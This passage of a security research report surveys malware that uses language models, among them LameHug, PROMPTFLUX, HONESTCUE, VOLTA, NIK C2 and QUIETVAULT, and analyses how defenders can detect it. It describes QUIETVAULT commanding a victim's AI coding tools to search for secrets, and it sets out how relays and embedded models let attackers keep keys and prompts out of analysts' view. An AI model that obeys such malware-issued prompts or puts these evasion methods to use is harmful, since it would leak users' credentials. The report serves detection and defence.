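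The fallback works only on computers where somebody has set up an OpenAI key, which most office computers lack. A person also has to write the prompts, whereas LameHug runs without a human operator. Talos found at least three versions and active servers, and concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working product rather than a proof of concept.

### AI tools on the victim's computer

QUIETVAULT, a JavaScript program, steals login tokens for GitHub and npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it also prompts any AI command-line tools it finds on the computer to search for other secrets. It then uploads the stolen data to a public GitHub repository.

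Such a tool usually has its own login and its provider's address, so QUIETVAULT needs no key, endpoint or model name. It still needs the prompt and a command to start the tool. Both are fairly good search targets, because there is little reason for an ordinary program to start somebody else's AI assistant and have it look for passwords.

The attackers can't choose the model or its settings, and some tools ask the user's permission before they read files. QUIETVAULT also can't use a model on a computer without an AI tool, but people with GitHub and npm tokens are mostly programmers, and many programmers have such a tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw QUIETVAULT in real operations, so LameHug isn't the only malware documented in the wild that uses a model while it runs.

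### Services without keys, and relays

Some AI services answer requests without a key, and so do private model servers whose owners haven't restricted access. Malware that used one would still contain a prompt and an endpoint. An obscure endpoint could be easier to search for than OpenAI's, because fewer harmless programs use it. The attacker would depend on a service that may limit the number of requests or close without notice, but the service would have no account to suspend and could only block network addresses or refuse certain requests. No published analysis of the families covered here describes one that uses a public service without a key. PromptLock comes closest, since its model server needs no commercial key.

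Attackers can keep more out of the file by using a relay. The malware contacts a server that the attacker runs, which adds the key and the prompt, sends the request to a model and returns the answer. The file then contains no key, prompt, provider's address or model name. It still contains the address of the attacker's server and the code that carries out the server's instructions, as conventional malware does. An analyst with only the file can't tell whether a model, a script or a person writes those instructions. For the same reason, Akamai couldn't rule out a hidden model behind the trojan that imitated a chat-completions address.

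This requires the attacker to run a server, which defenders can block or seize. One attraction of calling a provider directly is that it needs no such server. VOLTA, the password stealer that ranks a victim's assets, contacts only third-party services, which Help Net Security notes leaves no attacker-owned infrastructure to go after.

None of the analyses cited here confirms that an attacker used a relay. Attackers may rarely use relays, or they may use them often and analysts mistake the programs for ordinary trojans.

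### A model inside the malware

An attacker can avoid both the provider and the server by including a model in the malware. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models small enough for this can write working code. They chose seven freely available models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models had to write a simple backdoor and a program that lists the contents of folders, each in Python and in Lua. An automatic system checked every program and ran it in a sandbox.

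The main measure was Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts works. The researchers generated n = 10 programs for each prompt, counted the number c that worked, and calculated:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If two of the ten programs work, Pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, although a single attempt succeeds only 20% of the time. A model can therefore have a high Pass@5 even when most of its attempts fail.

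The table gives average Pass@5 over ten full runs. The detailed prompt divided the task into exact steps and included examples.

| Task | 360 million, plain request | 500 million, plain request | 1.5 billion, plain request | 1.5 billion, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List folders, Python | 53.9% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 100% |
| List folders, Lua | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, Python | 0% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 100% |
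| Backdoor, Lua | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

The four models with fewer than 300 million parameters never produced a working program. The larger models' results were fragile. When the researchers restricted which libraries the code could use, the largest model's score for listing folders in Python fell from 72.2% to zero. When they added to the detailed prompt an instruction to reason step by step in comments, the same model's Lua backdoor score fell from 99.2% to zero. Sending back error messages for up to ten repairs helped the largest model but did little for the smaller ones.

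The near-perfect scores in the last column depend on a prompt that is almost the program written out in English. Malware with an embedded model needs no API key or endpoint, but for now it needs a longer and more revealing prompt than LameHug's. If the attacker stores that prompt in readable form, analysts can find and understand it more easily.

Size is a further obstacle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common storage format, which is about 180 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM. Compressing it to four bits per parameter would reduce this to 750 megabytes, but Hortea and colleagues didn't test how much that would harm the results. A VirusTotal retrohunt skips files above 100 megabytes, which is room for about 200 million parameters at four bits each. A model that fits under this limit is too small to have written a working program in these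 tests, and a retrohunt would skip malware that contained a more capable one.

The experiments ran on a server with a 32-gigabyte graphics processor, and a victim's laptop would usually be much slower. Hortea and colleagues conclude that such models aren't yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malicious code. That could change with newer or specially trained models of the same size, since they used the models without further training and the strongest ones, from the Qwen2.5-Coder series, date from 2024.

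### What the known families leave in the file

PROMPTFLUX is the clearest example of malware that keeps its API key and prompts in the file. One version has Gemini rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour to evade antivirus signatures. The prompt requires each new version to include the original API key and the code for the next rewrite. A detection rule for that key could therefore keep matching after each rewrite, unless Gemini also disguised the key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the malware was still in development and could not compromise a victim's device.

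HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw in September 2025, contains readable prompts that look harmless. One requests a C# program that prints a greeting. Another requests a program that downloads and runs a file, as an ordinary software installer does. HONESTCUE compiles Gemini's code in memory and uses it to fetch further malware. The group thinks people would be unlikely to call the prompt malicious without knowing where it came from. A prompt hunt could therefore extract it and still rank it among the least suspicious results.

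The SesameOp backdoor contains an OpenAI key but no prompt. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes how the attackers leave encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor collects them, runs them, and posts the encrypted results to the same account. No model reads or writes these messages, so SesameOp isn't LLM-enabled malware. The key is in a settings text inside the backdoor, which is stored on disk XOR-encoded and decoded by a separate, heavily obfuscated program. A plain search for `T3BlbkFJ` would miss the stored file. A scan of the decoded backdoor could find the key and wrongly flag the malware as using a model.

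The table lists 12 programs or groups of programs that use a model, plus SesameOp. The entries come from the analysts who examined the samples, except those for NIK C2, which come from Mascellino's account of Talos's research. "Not stated" means the published analysis doesn't settle the question.

| Program | Key | Prompt | Endpoint | How analysts found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Readable | Readable | Readable | Search for traces |
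| LameHug | Readable after unpacking | Readable after unpacking, or Base64 | Not stated | Emails to officials |
| PromptLock | None needed | Readable | Not stated | Upload to VirusTotal |
| PROMPTFLUX | Readable | Readable | Readable | Search of VirusTotal uploads |
| HONESTCUE | Not stated | Readable | Not stated | Not stated |
| QUIETVAULT | None needed | Not stated | None needed | Not stated |
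| The three stealers that call GPT-3.5 | Not stated | Obfuscated | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Sliver dropper | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PromptSpy | Comes from the attackers' server | Readable after unpacking | Not stated | Uploads to VirusTotal |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Placeholders in the public build | Readable | Not stated | Search for traces |
| VOLTA | Encrypted, but recoverable | Readable | Readable | Search for traces |
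| NIK C2 | Comes from the operator or the victim | Comes from the operator | Not stated | Not stated |
| SesameOp | Encoded with the rest of the backdoor | None | Not stated | Investigation of a break-in |

Of the 12 programs that use a model, three are known to contain a readable, working key, six don't, and the analyses don't establish whether the other three do. Eight have a readable prompt in at least one version, so a search for prompts is more likely to succeed than a search for keys, although some prompts, like HONESTCUE's, have harmless wording. The endpoint column has the most gaps, because analysts usually name the service that a program calls without saying how the file stores the address.

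SentinelLABS's premise is that malware using language models must include keys and prompts. This is wrong for keys, since at least four of the programs work without a key in the file. The only documented exception for prompts is NIK C2.

Four of the programs first described in 2026 (PromptSpy, CLOSEDQUORUM, VOLTA and NIK C2) have no readable, working key in the copies analysts examined. HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first described that February, may have one, but the published analysis doesn't say where its key is. The four cases don't necessarily show that attackers were trying to avoid key searches. CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA receive each customer's key at build time, and CLOSEDQUORUM's customers could have copies with readable keys. Only VOLTA's encryption looks like an attempt to hide the key, and it is weak.

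VOLTA can run without a key, in which case it sends the stolen data over Telegram without the model's assessment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*. A copy can therefore contain a prompt and an endpoint even if its buyer never uses the AI feature.

Searches for AI-related code or text found at least four of the eight programs with readable prompts, which skews the table toward such programs. Suppose 100 malware families exist and half hide their prompts. If searches find 20 of the 50 families with readable prompts and 1 of the 50 with hidden prompts, then 95% of the known families (20 of 21) have readable prompts, although only half of all families do.

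Only LameHug and SesameOp were clearly discovered through an attack, and SesameOp's attackers hid the whole backdoor. Two programs are too few to give a percentage, and SesameOp calls no model, but neither program supports the idea that attackers nearly always leave their traces unhidden.

### What network monitoring can still see

Malware that calls an online model has to make a connection, even if the file hides the address. Microsoft published a search for its security software that lists every program that has contacted `api.openai.com` from a company's computers, with the number of connections, days and devices for each. An unfamiliar program that appears on one device is worth investigating, unlike a web browser that appears on thousands.

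SC Media reports that Talos recommends looking for combinations of behavior, because companies can't easily block AI providers or Discord. For CLOSEDQUORUM, the behaviors include an unfamiliar Windows program contacting AI providers, similar requests to several models within a short time, and messages to Discord from the same program. VOLTA's requests also leave from the victim's computer, but Microsoft's search would miss them because they go to OpenRouter. The search would need a longer list of addresses to cover OpenRouter, Gemini, Hugging Face and other providers.

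The method works least well where legitimate AI use is common. The list might show a familiar name for SesameOp, because attackers loaded it through an ordinary Windows program in an operation that had already compromised several of Microsoft's Visual Studio utilities. With QUIETVAULT, the program that contacts the provider may be the programmer's usual AI assistant, so defenders would have to notice that an unknown script started it. With a relay, the network shows only a connection to the attacker's server.

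Because NIK C2 searches for a key, a company could detect it by setting `OPENAI_API_KEY` to a decoy key on computers that don't need one. Any request that used the decoy would be treated as a sign of a break-in. This would fail whenever the operator supplied a key through the panel.

### What the provider can see

The connection to a provider is encrypted, so a company that watches its network can normally see where a request goes but not what it contains. The provider still receives the prompt in readable form, including when the prompt is never in the file, as with NIK C2, and when a relay forwards requests to a commercial model. A relay may make the attacker easier for the provider to notice, because requests about many victims can arrive through one account.

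Providers have already acted on this information. After Microsoft reported SesameOp, OpenAI identified a key and an account that the attackers had probably used, and disabled both. OpenAI also confirmed from its records that the account had not used any models. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to make Gemini refuse requests like the malware's.

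However, a provider that can read a prompt can't always tell that it came from malware. The provider sees HONESTCUE's request for a short C# program, but not the malware that will run the result. When NIK C2 uses a victim's key, the request comes from a real customer's computer and account, so the provider would have to notice that the content or timing was unusual for that customer.

A New York University group that includes the lead researcher on PromptLock proposes hiding identifiers in documents that a company leaves on its file servers (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*). If malware submits such a document to a model, the provider's filter recognizes the identifier and blocks the request before the model reads it, so the method doesn't depend on judging the prompt.

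The method has two forms. The first marks real documents by replacing ordinary spaces with similar ones, inserting invisible characters, and swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. The second has a small language model write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and can also add the character changes. Each identifier carries a cryptographic code that random text is extremely unlikely to match, and there were no false positives in the tests.

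Both forms survived ordinary copying and routine text cleaning every time. Decoys with both kinds of marking kept a 97% recovery rate against deliberate attempts to remove the marks, but a badly chosen combination of marks reduced the rate to zero. In a trial against ransomware modeled on PromptLock, the filter blocked the attack while the malware was still examining files, before it encrypted any.

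This filter only works if the provider installs it and the malware sends the text of documents to the model. LameHug would get past it because its model only writes the commands that copy documents and never receives the documents. The original PromptLock would also get past it, since its open model runs on a server with no outside provider to install the filter.

If malware runs a model on the victim's own computer, there is no connection to a model provider to detect, and no provider can see the malware's requests. Hortea and colleagues suggest that defenders look instead for unusual memory use, a processor that stays busy, and pauses while the model generates text. If a small model often fails, the malware may also repeat a recognizable cycle of generating code, running it, getting an error and trying again. Nobody has yet tested these proposals on real malware, and video games and legitimate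 local AI software also use a lot of memory and processing power.
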